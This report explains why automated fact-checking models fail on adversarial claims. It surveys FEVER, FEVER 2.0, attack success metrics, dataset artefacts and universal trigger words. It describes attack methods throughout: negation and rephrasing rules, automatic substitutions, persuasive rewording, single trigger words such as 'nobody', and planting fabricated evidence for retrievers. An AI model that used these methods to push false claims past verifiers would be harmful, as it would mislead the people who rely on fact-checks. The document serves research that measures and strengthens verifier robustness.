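# Adversarial Examples in Automated Fact-Checking: Why Claim Verification Models Are Brittle

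## What is a claim verifier, and what makes a claim adversarial?

Automated fact-checking uses software to check factual statements against written sources. The main component is a claim verifier, a model that takes a claim and some evidence and outputs whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. The appeal is speed, because *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) notes that a professional fact-checker can spend several hours or days on one claim.

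Many verifiers are brittle, meaning they lose accuracy when someone rewords a claim, even if the rewording doesn't change whether the claim is true. Researchers call a claim adversarial when someone has written or altered it to make the verifier err. Making one takes little ingenuity. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) used simple rewriting rules that lowered the accuracy of the systems of the day by 11 to 29 percentage points.

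### One claim from start to finish

Claim detection picks out claims worth checking, such as the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the USA. The retriever, which searches a collection of documents for evidence, then has to find two sentences, because neither is enough to verify the claim alone. One, from the Wikipedia page on the riots, gives their location as Los Angeles County. The other, from the page on the county, describes it as the most populous in the country.

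The verifier then reads the claim with the two sentences and outputs its verdict, Supported. Some systems also write a justification, a text that explains the verdict. Here it might be that the riots happened in Los Angeles County, the most populous US county. According to Guo and colleagues, a justification must do more than list sources. It must explain how the evidence leads to the verdict and what assumptions the system made, and it should reflect the model's actual reasoning even when the verdict is wrong. Few systems attempted this when Kotonya and Toni (2020) surveyed the field in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*.

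A fact-checking system can find the right evidence and reason correctly about it but still give the wrong answer. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The retriever found the sentence that refutes it. The verifier, a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.5, wrote out reasoning that correctly concluded "refuted", but then put "supported" in its verdict field. An automatic check rejected that verdict because no passage backed it, and substituted Not Enough Info, which was also wrong.

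### FEVER and its score

The Rodney King claim comes from FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), the standard benchmark in this field. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built it from the introductory sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators wrote short claims from single sentences, then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping one person or place for another, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate pass, annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim and recorded the sentences that justified the label. FEVER contains 185,445 claims, each with one of three labels.

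Supported and Refuted describe how a claim relates to the evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer these words to "true" and "false" because most systems never assess whether the evidence is right. Not Enough Info covers every claim that cannot be settled from Wikipedia, and annotators were told to use it strictly. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer is not enough to label "Shakira is Canadian" Refuted, because a person can hold two citizenships. Some later studies drop Not Enough Info and keep only true and false.

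The main measure is the FEVER score, which asks for the right label and the right evidence together:

FEVER score = (claims with the correct label and, unless that label is Not Enough Info, at least one complete set of gold evidence) / (all claims)

Gold evidence is the evidence that annotators marked as correct. It must be complete, so a system that answers Supported for the Rodney King claim but returns only the sentence about the riots gets no credit. If several sets of sentences would each be sufficient, the system needs to return only one. For example, a single sentence about the series *Just William* proves that the actress Lily James has been on TV. A pair of sentences, one about her role in *Downton Abbey* and one about what *Downton Abbey* is, also proves it, but neither sentence in the pair is enough alone.

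Requiring evidence lowers some systems' scores much more than others'. The FEVER dataset's first baseline, in 2018, got 50.9% of labels right but only 31.9% when it also had to supply the correct evidence, so more than a third of its correct labels came without the required evidence. The score of that year's competition winner, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), fell only four points, from 68.2% to 64.2%.

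A program that answers Not Enough Info to every claim scores 33.3% on the balanced test set, because that label needs no evidence. The gold evidence is also incomplete. Annotators working at normal speed found about 72% of the evidence that colleagues without a suggested time limit found, so a system can return a valid evidence sentence and get no credit. AVeriTeC, a newer benchmark of real-world claims checked against the web, adds a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. It still ties the verdict to the evidence. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that a correct verdict counts only if the evidence scores above a set threshold.

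### Two kinds of edit

The idea of an adversarial example came from image recognition, where researchers changed a model's answer by altering pixels too slightly for a person to see. Text has no equivalent, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An adversarial claim is therefore a useful test only if its correct verdict is known. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, count an altered claim as valid when it is grammatical, has the right label and follows the rules of the task. In the samples they inspected, 89.5% of the claims made with hand-written rules were valid, compared with only 34% of those from an automatic paraphrasing method.

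Their example is the film *Bullitt*. The evidence describes it as a 1968 thriller directed by Peter Yates and produced by Philip D'Antoni. The original claim is "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", and its label is Refuted, on the natural reading that the evidence names the only director. Now consider two edits:

| Edited claim | Kind of edit | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt. | Label-preserving | Refuted, as before |
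| Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni. | Label-changing | Supported |

A brittle verifier can fail on either kind of edit. It may change its verdict when the sentence is reordered, which means it is reacting to form, or keep the same verdict when the sentence is negated, which means it is missing a "not" that reverses the claim. Testing only one kind of edit can be misleading. A verifier that answers Refuted to every claim would pass every label-preserving test on refuted claims and fail every label-changing one.

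Edits to numbers can also either preserve or change the correct verdict. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) write digits as words, so "350" becomes "three hundred fifty" and the verdict should stay the same. They also change the value along with its form, so a true claim about a US unemployment rate of "3.5%" becomes a false one about "six percent".

A rewording can matter even when nobody intends harm. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rewrites claims in ordinary ways. The evidence, a table or figure from a scientific paper, stays fixed, and the test compares the verdicts before and after the rewrite. This comparison detects instability, but one still needs the correct label to tell whether a change is an error.

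Attackers can change the evidence as well as the claim. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, distinguish changes to claims, changes to evidence (such as planting a fabricated article where the retriever will find it), and changes to claim-evidence pairs, where both are altered together. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, paired the claim that Tim Roth is an American actor with a biography doctored to make him American. The correct verdict is Supported, even though the real Tim Roth is English, so a model that relies on what it learned about him in training will get it wrong.

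This report mainly covers claim rewording, as does most of the research. Liu and colleagues count 38 attacks on claims and 13 on evidence. Rewording is also the easiest change for an outsider to make, because someone who spreads a falsehood chooses its words but usually has little control over what Wikipedia contains.

### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. A fall from 90% to 72% is a drop of 18 percentage points, or a relative drop of 20% (18 ÷ 90). A "20% drop" could mean either a relative drop or a drop in percentage points, and the two can differ widely when the starting accuracy is low.

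Attack success rate (ASR) leaves out the claims that the verifier got wrong to begin with:

ASR = (originally correct verdicts that become wrong) / (originally correct verdicts)

Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. Someone then rewords all 1,000, and the verifier still gets 720 of those 900 right. The other 180 verdicts are now wrong, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 180/900, or 20%.

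The figures so far are not enough to calculate the verifier's current accuracy, because they omit the 100 claims it misjudged at the start. Rewording can accidentally correct its verdicts on some of those claims.

| Originally wrong verdicts that become right | Accuracy after | Drop in points | Relative drop | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 18 | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 77% | 13 | 14.4% | 20% |
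| 100 | 82% | 8 | 8.9% | 20% |

The ASR is the same in every row, while the drop in points more than halves. Even in the top row, where no wrong verdict becomes right by accident, the drop is smaller than the ASR because the 180 broken verdicts are divided by 1,000 for the drop and by 900 for the ASR.

ASR can also be calculated separately for each direction of attack. Evasion makes a false claim pass as true, and sabotage makes a true claim come out as false. The evasion rate is the share of false claims that the verifier first judged correctly but got wrong after the attack, and the sabotage rate is the same share for true claims. Suppose the 900 correct verdicts were split evenly between true and false claims, and 150 of the 180 failures were sabotage. Then the sabotage rate is 33% and the evasion rate is under 7%, both far from the overall 20%.

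In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) reworded FEVER claims in persuasive language and tested RoBERTa, an older language model that they had trained to answer true or false. With gold evidence and a randomly chosen persuasion technique, accuracy fell 17.9 points, from 94.3% to 76.4%. Evasion was 7.0% and sabotage 39.2%. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, those rates combine to an overall ASR of roughly 22 to 24%, which would have lowered accuracy by about 21 points or more if no other verdicts had changed. The measured drop is smaller, so some verdicts that were wrong before must have become right. That would make sense if the rewording made the model more likely to answer "false" in general, because it would then catch some false claims it had earlier accepted.

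With three labels, an attack can also turn a correct Supported or Refuted verdict into Not Enough Info. This raises the ASR but is not evasion or sabotage in the strict sense.

A model's score on reworded claims means little without its score on the original claims. Aarnes and Setty report that GPT-5.4 Pro judged 74.0% of label-changing number edits correctly, only 4.1 points below its 78.1% on the original true claims. Its accuracy varied widely by type of edit, from 17% on one to 93% on another.

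### Telling bad reading from bad search

When a complete system misjudges a reworded claim, the final verdict does not show whether the retriever missed the evidence or the verifier misinterpreted it. Researchers separate these two errors by changing the evidence they give the verifier.

In the gold-evidence setting, researchers skip retrieval and give the verifier the evidence that annotators selected. Any errors that remain do not come from retrieval. If the verifier classifies a reworded claim correctly in this setting but the complete system gets it wrong, retrieval is probably the cause.

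A claim-only model is given the claim without any evidence, so on a three-label test with balanced classes it should score little better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. In 2019 Schuster and colleagues trained the language model BERT this way on FEVER, and it reached 61.7%. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar figure for RoBERTa, 61.5% from claims alone against 88.9% with evidence. With only two labels the figures were 79.1% and 92.2%, so the evidence added 13 points instead of 27. A high score on such a test is therefore weak proof that a verifier uses the evidence.

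Gold-evidence scores also need care, because claims labelled Not Enough Info have no gold evidence and the experimenter has to supply a substitute. For the original FEVER dataset, Thorne and colleagues tried both random Wikipedia sentences and sentences from the page closest to the claim. Their best model in 2018 scored 88.0% with the random sentences and 80.8% with the related ones. Random text is easy to recognise as irrelevant. In the complete pipeline, where the retriever routinely returns related but unhelpful sentences, the model trained on random text did worse than the one trained on related text.

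A good score on gold evidence also does not carry over to a system that must search for its own evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues first gave their Qwen 3.5 system small collections built from the annotated evidence, where a single search nearly always found the evidence it needed. They then had it check the same 293 claims, without rewording them, against the full source collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset.

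## How much accuracy was lost in the first adversarial tests?

The first broad tests of fact-checking systems on adversarial claims date from 2019. In March of that year, Thorne and Vlachos rewrote FEVER claims with simple rules and tested six systems of the 2018 generation on them. Every system lost accuracy. Athene, a system from the Technical University of Darmstadt that had come third in the 2018 FEVER competition, lost the most. Its accuracy fell 29 points, from 68.0% on the original claims to 38.8% on the rewritten ones, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

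### Rules drawn from the training data

Thorne and Vlachos suspected that the people who wrote FEVER's claims had relied on a few stock sentence patterns. They counted pairs of neighbouring words in the training claims and found that "is a", "directed by" and "was born" were among the most common. A model trained on such claims might perform poorly when the same facts were phrased differently, so they wrote 65 rules that turned the common patterns into less familiar ones.

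Of these rules, 23 kept the claim's meaning, for instance by switching a sentence from the active to the passive voice. Another 19 negated the claim, and the remaining 23 both negated and rephrased it. No rule changed the evidence, so the new claims needed no new evidence. The rules turned the 2,708 development-set claims that matched one of the patterns into 29,495 new claims.

For most systems, accuracy fell furthest on negated claims. One verifier, the decomposable attention model, matches words in the claim with words in the evidence. With gold evidence, it lost 12 points on rewrites that kept the meaning, 32 on simple negations and 40 on negations that also rephrased the claim. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the negated claims had only two possible labels and the others had three. Still, the pattern fits Thorne and Vlachos's suggestion that these models depend heavily on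 the words that claim and evidence share. Adding "not" to a claim reverses its meaning but barely changes which words it shares with the evidence.

Athene was an exception. It lost 28 points on the rewrites that kept the meaning and only 15 to 18 on the negations. Thorne and Vlachos found that it labeled most of the rewritten claims Supported.

### Three ways of rewriting a claim

In November 2019, the same two researchers and two colleagues at Amazon published a fuller study. Thorne and colleagues cut the number of rules to 61 and compared them with two automatic methods.

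SEARs (semantically equivalent adversarial rules), a method developed for other language tasks, looks for small substitutions that change a model's answer but are supposed to keep the meaning. Thorne and colleagues used three sets of these substitutions. They derived one from the errors of the 2018 competition winner on all 9,999 development claims, which took over two months of computing, and another from a sample of 1,000 claims, which took about a day. The third set came from earlier work on film reviews.

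The other automatic method was a paraphraser. It replaced nouns and adjectives with related words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, then translated the sentence into another language and back.

The tests targeted the four best systems from the 2018 competition and two baselines. All six searched Wikipedia and then judged the claim, but they combined evidence differently. Thorne and colleagues report in their account of the competition that the winning system, from the team UNC, joined all the sentences it had selected and judged them together. The system from University College London (UCL) judged each sentence separately and then merged the verdicts. Papelo, which had come fourth, used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Both baselines used a simple search method called TF-IDF, which looks for pages and sentences that share words with the claim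 and gives rare words more weight. To judge the claim, one baseline used the decomposable attention model and the other used ESIM, both neural networks of the period.

The table shows how the six systems did on claims that fitted the rules, before and after rewriting.

| System (2018 generation) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FEVER score before | FEVER score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 75.58% | 57.26% | 73.87% | 56.36% |
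| UNC | 70.27% | 50.35% | 68.77% | 48.85% |
| UCL | 74.67% | 51.35% | 67.37% | 45.25% |
| Athene | 67.56% | 36.84% | 62.76% | 31.53% |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 49.75% | 37.34% | 32.83% | 20.72% |
| TF-IDF + decomposable attention | 46.49% | 37.44% | 27.73% | 18.32% |

The baselines lost only 9 and 12 points of accuracy, but their accuracy was lower to begin with. The ESIM baseline lost 25% of its original accuracy, about the same as Papelo's 24%, while Athene lost 45%.

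Rewriting the claims lowered Papelo's FEVER score by 17.5 points, from 73.9% to 56.4%. Thorne and colleagues describe the effect of the rules on Papelo as marginal, and its score on the rewritten claims was close to the 57% it had scored in the 2018 competition. But the claims that fitted the rules were easier for Papelo than the competition's claims had been, so a comparison with the competition score understates the loss.

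### Where the failure lies

Thorne and colleagues also ran the two baseline verifiers with gold evidence. The decomposable attention model's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 62.6%, and ESIM's fell from 83.6% to 60.7%. Because the verifiers were given the correct evidence, these drops of 20 to 23 points came entirely from errors in classifying the claims.

The losses were larger here than in the complete baseline systems. Poor search had already caused the complete systems to get many verdicts wrong before anyone reworded a claim, so they had fewer correct verdicts to lose.

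Thorne and colleagues did not run the four competition systems with gold evidence, but for three of them, the retrieval results also suggest that the verifier caused most of the loss in accuracy. Athene's retriever found the gold evidence for 86.0% of the original claims that needed it and 80.9% of the rewritten ones. That five-point drop in recall cannot account for the system's 31-point drop in accuracy. UNC lost 6 points of recall and 20 of accuracy, and UCL lost 5 and 23. Recall probably fell so little because these retrievers relied largely on matching keywords, and the rules mostly reordered the words of a claim or added common ones.

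Papelo was different because its recall dropped from 71.5% to 50.0%. It chose evidence sentences with a trained model that judged whether each sentence settled the claim, and the rewording caused that model to make errors too. Papelo then labeled most of the rewritten claims Not Enough Info, and still got credit when that label was right.

The March experiment shows how much this habit helped. Papelo's FEVER score fell from 66.4% to 28.8% when Thorne and Vlachos scored only the negations that also rephrased the claim, none of which had Not Enough Info as the correct verdict.

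### Potency and resilience

By producing bad claims, an attack can cause many apparent errors that may not be the system's fault. One of the hand-written rules turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". SEARs often replaced "a" with "the" and sometimes deleted "only", which can change the correct verdict. The paraphraser replaced names with pronouns, leaving it unclear whom the claim was about.

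Thorne and colleagues therefore scored attacks on two things, how many errors they caused and how many of their claims were valid:

Correctness rate = (valid claims) / (claims inspected)

Potency = average over all systems of (1 − FEVER score on the attack's claims)

Adjusted potency = correctness rate × potency

These terms are from March 2019, but the November papers call the unadjusted figure "raw potency" and the adjusted figure "potency".

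The six systems had an average FEVER score of 42.16% on claims generated with the SEARs substitutions derived from the full development set, so the potency was 100 − 42.16 = 57.84. The researchers judged 62.5% of a sample of about 100 claims to be valid, which gives an adjusted potency of 0.625 × 57.84 = 36.15.

| Attack | Potency | Correctness rate | Adjusted potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5% | 56.53 |
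| No attack (original claims) | 44.79 | 97.0% | 43.46 |
| SEARs, full development set | 57.84 | 62.5% | 36.15 |
| SEARs, sample of 1,000 claims | 53.90 | 55.0% | 29.65 |
| SEARs, film reviews | 47.36 | 50.0% | 23.68 |
| Paraphraser | 65.64 | 34.0% | 22.32 |

The original claims rank second, ahead of every automatic method. The systems were already failing on 45% of them, and potency counts those failures as well as new ones. An attack's damage is better measured by how far its potency exceeds the original claims' 44.79. By that measure, the rules added 18 points, the best SEARs set added 13, and the film-review set added less than 3.

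Even the extra 13 points are doubtful. Multiplying by the correctness rate penalises an attack for its invalid claims but leaves those claims in the error count. If the systems failed on every invalid claim, they failed on only about a third of the valid claims from the best SEARs set, which is a lower error rate than with no attack. For the paraphraser, 66% of claims were invalid and the error rate was also 66%, so there might have been no errors on valid claims. These are extreme cases, and the systems probably did much worse on valid claims than this. But the hand-written rules are the only attack in the table that still looks effective under the same assumption, with the systems failing on about 59% of the valid claims.

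Resilience is the matching score for systems. It averages a system's FEVER scores across the attacks and gives more weight to attacks with more valid claims:

Resilience = sum over attacks of (correctness rate × FEVER score) / sum over attacks of (correctness rate)

Resilience scores weight each set of claims by its validity, so a set that is 89.5% valid counts more than two and a half times as much as one that is 34% valid. Papelo came first with a resilience of 58.7%, followed by UNC with 51.1%, UCL with 50.1% and Athene with 44.0%. The baselines scored 26.9% and 22.3%. Apart from Papelo, the order matched that of the 2018 competition. Papelo probably led partly because it often answered Not Enough Info.

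### FEVER 2.0: build, break and fix

Thorne and Vlachos had written their rules as a sample entry for a public competition. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes its three phases. First, "builders" submitted fact-checking systems trained on FEVER. Then "breakers" wrote claims intended to defeat them, and finally "fixers" tried to repair the systems.

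Breakers could submit up to 1,000 new claims, split equally among the three labels. Before submitting, they could test 50 claims twice a day on the eight competing systems and see the resulting FEVER scores, but this service gave them no access to the systems' inner workings. The organisers checked the submitted claims for validity, gave half to the fixers and kept the other half as a secret test.

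Three breaker teams qualified, and the organisers entered their own rules as a baseline. The teams went well beyond rewording, for example with claims that combined several facts or required date arithmetic. Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) report in *DeSePtion* the number of test claims from each breaker and each breaker's potency before adjustment. They were the Columbia University team, CUNLP, which took part in all three phases.

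| Breaker | Test claims | Potency | Correctness rate | Adjusted potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 79.97 | 84.81% | 66.83 |
| CUNLP | 501 | 68.51 | 81.44% | 55.79 |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 79.66 | 64.71% | 51.54 |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 60.34 | 82.33% | 49.68 |

NbAuzDrLqg caused almost as many errors as TMLab but finished third of four because more than a third of its claims were invalid. All three teams finished ahead of the organisers' rules.

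The eight systems were the four leaders from 2018, the original FEVER baseline and three newcomers. Two of the newcomers, DOMLIN and CUNLP, used BERT, a 2018 language model that had learned from large amounts of text before its training on FEVER.

| System | FEVER score, ordinary test | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo (2018) | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| UCL (2018) | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| DOMLIN (2019) | 68.46% | 35.82% |
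| CUNLP (2019) | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC (2018) | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| Athene (2018) | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI (2019) | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| FEVER baseline (2018) | 27.45% | 11.06% |

Every system scored far lower on the breakers' claims. The difference between the two columns can't be attributed to rewording alone, because the breakers' claims were often harder in substance and many had no original version to compare with. Still, a better score on ordinary claims did not guarantee a better score on adversarial ones. DOMLIN beat UCL by 6 points on the ordinary test, but the two tied on resilience.

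The scores are also low in absolute terms. A program that answered Not Enough Info to every claim would have scored about 33% on resilience, assuming the secret half of each submission was as balanced as the whole. Five of the eight systems scored lower. Papelo again came first. Its tendency to default to Not Enough Info had protected it in the earlier experiments.

The ranking also depends on the formula for resilience, which weights each breaker by its correctness rate, regardless of how many claims it contributed. TMLab's 79 test claims therefore carried about 27% of the weight, slightly more than the organisers' 498. Because the gaps between neighbouring systems are often small, a few dozen claims could move a system up or down the table.

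Only CUNLP submitted a repaired system, which raised its resilience by 3.7 points to 36.6%.

### One dataset, one encyclopaedia, one generation of models

All these results come from FEVER, whose claims are simpler than most that professionals check. Hidey and colleagues found that 83% of the supported and refuted claims in its development set needed only one piece of evidence, and that 18% of its claims contained a date. Professional fact-checkers often have to combine several sources and check claims about numbers. A system that loses 20 points on FEVER could lose more or less on a politician's speech.

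The hand-written rules also targeted the habits of FEVER's annotators. The results show that models trained on FEVER perform poorly on sentences unlike those in FEVER. A model trained on more varied claims might lose less accuracy under the same rules, but the 2019 experiments did not test one.

Thorne and colleagues also treated Wikipedia as fixed, so their study could not show what happens when sources disagree or when someone plants a false one.

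Newer models have done better on similar tests. In 2026 Leite and colleagues ran standard attacks on three verifiers, built from RoBERTa, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and none lost more than 10 points on FEVER with gold evidence. These tests used different attacks from those in 2019 and only two labels, so the results don't show how much brittleness has changed since then.

*ProoFVer* (2021) reports a verifier that labelled 82.8% of the FEVER 2.0 claims correctly. This figure can't be compared with the resilience scores, which are calculated from FEVER scores rather than label accuracy. It can be roughly compared with the 48.1% label accuracy of Hidey and colleagues' repaired system on the half of the claims released to fixers. That is a large improvement in two years, but the 2021 verifier had also trained on other claims from the same competition's participants, so its training data included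 the kinds of attack used in the test.

Such mismatches are common. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that most studies of attacks on claims still used FEVER or FEVER 2.0, and that researchers had not agreed on which models and measures to use or how far an attack may alter a claim.

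## Why do verifiers rely on wording instead of evidence?

Training rewards a verifier for outputting the right label, regardless of which part of the input it used. If certain phrases occur mostly in false claims, a model can reduce its training errors by predicting Refuted when those phrases appear. It will then look accurate on any test whose claims came from the same writers. Researchers call such a phrase a dataset artefact, because it comes from how people built the dataset and has nothing to do with the evidence, and they call a model's learned reliance on it a shortcut.

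FEVER was likely to contain artefacts because its annotators wrote many false claims by altering true ones, and an easy way to make a sentence false is to insert "did not". Schuster and colleagues found that 83% of occurrences of "did not" in the training set were in Refuted claims, even though only about 20% of the claims were Refuted. The figures for "refused to", "failed to" and "yet to" were 87%, 88% and 90%.

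A verifier that relies on a shortcut like this gives the same answer even when the facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until she won one in July 2019. A verifier that answers Refuted whenever a claim contains "failed to" would have been wrong before that win and right after it, without using evidence in either case.

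### Measuring the link between a phrase and a label

The percentages above are a poor guide to which phrases matter most. A phrase that occurs only twice, both times in Refuted claims, scores 100%, but a model gains almost nothing by learning it. Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked phrases by local mutual information (LMI), which also takes into account how common a phrase is:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

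Here w is a phrase and l is a label. The term p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are w in a claim labeled l. The term p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that are in claims labeled l, and p(l) is the same share for all phrase occurrences. The logarithm is zero when the phrase and label are unrelated, and it grows as the phrase better predicts the label.

Suppose a small dataset contains 10,000 two-word phrases, 2,000 of them in Refuted claims, so p(l) is 0.2. With natural logarithms, three phrases might score as follows:

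| Phrase | Occurrences | In Refuted claims | p(l given w) | LMI for Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 100 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.008 × log 4 ≈ 0.0111 |
| A rare phrase | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.0002 × log 5 ≈ 0.0003 |
| "in the" | 500 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.01 × log 1 = 0 |

"Did not" scores more than thirty times as high as the rare phrase, although the rare phrase predicts the label perfectly.

In the real dataset, most of the ten top-ranked phrases for Refuted were negations, which were also strong predictors in the development set. The cues for the other labels were weaker. Some of the top phrases for Not Enough Info were names, such as "Will Ferrell", that never occurred in the development claims. Schuster and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 highest-ranked phrases could bias 34% of the Refuted claims in the development set, 33% of the Supported claims and 16% of the Not Enough Info claims. These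 phrases can therefore account for only part of a verifier's accuracy.

### What the claim alone can predict

In 2019, a BERT model given only the claims, without evidence, scored 61.7% on FEVER. With evidence, the decomposable attention baseline scored 52.1%, and NSMN, the verifier from the team that won the 2018 competition, scored 69.7%, only 8 points above the claim-only model.

A claim-only model could also do well because it has learned facts about the world. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of InferSent, an older sentence classifier, on the claims alone. One started with word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) learned from a large body of text, and the other started with random vectors. The version with learned vectors scored 57.3% and the random version scored 54.1%, so the knowledge in the word vectors added only about 3 points. The random version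 was 21 points better than guessing. This test does not show how much knowledge contributed to BERT's score, since BERT had trained on Wikipedia itself.

How people collect claims strongly affects how much the wording reveals about the label. The dataset in *AmbiFC* (2021) takes its claims from real questions, so no annotator had to invent a falsehood. A BERT model given only the claim chose correctly between Supported and Refuted 71.7% of the time, barely better than the 68.6% it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

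### A test that wording cannot solve

To find out whether verifiers used the evidence, Schuster and colleagues built a test in which the claim's wording could not predict the label. They started with a claim and its evidence from FEVER, then wrote a new claim and new evidence that reversed the facts but kept the same label. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs. One set is about the television network Telemundo:

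| | Real evidence: it broadcasts in Spanish | Invented evidence: it broadcasts in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: it is an English-language network | Refuted | Supported |
| Claim: it is a Spanish-language network | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim appears twice, once with each label. A claim-only model receives the same input both times, so it gives the same answer. If that answer is Supported or Refuted, it is right once and wrong once, so the model scores exactly 50% on every complete set of four, whatever phrases it has learned. The same argument applies to a model that receives only the evidence.

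The full symmetric test has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. The table compares accuracy on the Supported and Refuted claims in FEVER's development set with accuracy on the newly created pairs.

| Verifier (2019) | FEVER development set | New pairs | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 |

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of the fall. Two people independently labelled 285 of the pairs, and their labels matched the dataset's in 94% of cases.

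The gap of 6 to 9 points between these verifiers' scores and 50% understates their advantage over a model with no evidence. The 50% figure for a claim-only model applies to complete sets of four pairs, but the scores above leave out the originals. A claim-only model that judges an original pair correctly must get the same claim wrong when the evidence is reversed, so it can get only one of the three new pairs right. Schuster and colleagues chose only originals that NSMN had judged correctly. If its 58.7% covers all three new pairs in each set, its accuracy on complete sets was about 69%. NSMN did use the evidence, though far less reliably than its FEVER score suggested.

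### The same test in Chinese

CHEF is a dataset of 10,000 real-world Chinese claims with annotated evidence, introduced in *CHEF* (2022). In *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?*, Zhang, Guo and Vlachos (2024) used local mutual information (LMI) to find words in CHEF that were associated with particular labels. The cues were topics, not negation, which had predicted Refuted in FEVER. Words such as "virus" and "vaccine" were associated with Refuted, while "movie" and "Ministry of Foreign Affairs" were associated with Supported. Of the occurrences of "Ministry of Foreign Affairs", 92% were in Supported claims. About 66% of health claims were Refuted, compared with at most 28% of claims about culture.

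Zhang and colleagues suggest that these cues reflect what Chinese fact-checkers are free to examine. They tend to avoid criticism of politics and the economy and focus on everyday matters such as health. A dataset of real claims can therefore still contain shortcuts, because the choice of which claims to check can also create them.

One symmetric test started with 250 claim-evidence pairs from CHEF. GPT-4 wrote reversed claims and evidence for them, which gave 750 new pairs. The best verifier trained on CHEF, a Chinese version of the language model DeBERTa, fell from 86.69% on the originals to 57.84% on the new pairs.

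| Verifier (2024 study) | 250 originals | 750 new pairs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 76.35% | 38.56% | 49.06% |
| Attention-based | 78.96% | 39.98% | 51.01% |
| Graph-based | 79.55% | 39.61% | 49.59% |
| Chinese DeBERTa | 86.69% | 57.84% | 65.01% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80.00% | 53.73% | 60.30% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.60% | 65.20% | 70.30% |

Three of the verifiers scored below 40% on the new pairs, which is worse than guessing but roughly what a model that ignored the evidence would score. If such a model got 76.35% of the originals right, as BERT did, it would get only 23.65% right when the same claims were paired with reversed evidence, and exactly half of the pairs with new claims. It would therefore average 41% on the 750 new pairs and exactly 50% on all 1,000. BERT and the attention-based and graph-based models all scored within about a point of 50% on the full set, so as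 far as this test can show, they gained nothing from the evidence.

DeBERTa's 65% on the full set shows that it used the evidence to some extent. Some of its errors may come from the test itself, since two native speakers who checked a quarter of the pairs agreed with the labels only 89% of the time. The GPT-4-Turbo row is a weaker comparison because a related model wrote the new pairs.

### Single words that shift many verdicts

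If a verifier has learned to associate a word with a label, adding that word to many different claims should push their verdicts towards the label. A word or short phrase that does this is called a universal trigger. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes an automatic search that found such triggers using a model's gradients, which estimate how changing the input would affect the output.

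One test used SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence cut the ESIM model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03% on pairs where that sentence had originally followed from the first. The accuracy of a different model, which had not been used to find the word, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. Since the same word caused both models to fail, the weakness probably came from their shared training data rather than from one model's design.

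Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, applied the method to a RoBERTa verifier trained on FEVER. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases of a label or assigns the label wrongly. The ten best triggers for each change of label lowered F1 from 0.866 to 0.602 on average. Triggers meant to turn Supported into Refuted lowered it from 0.938 to 0.060.

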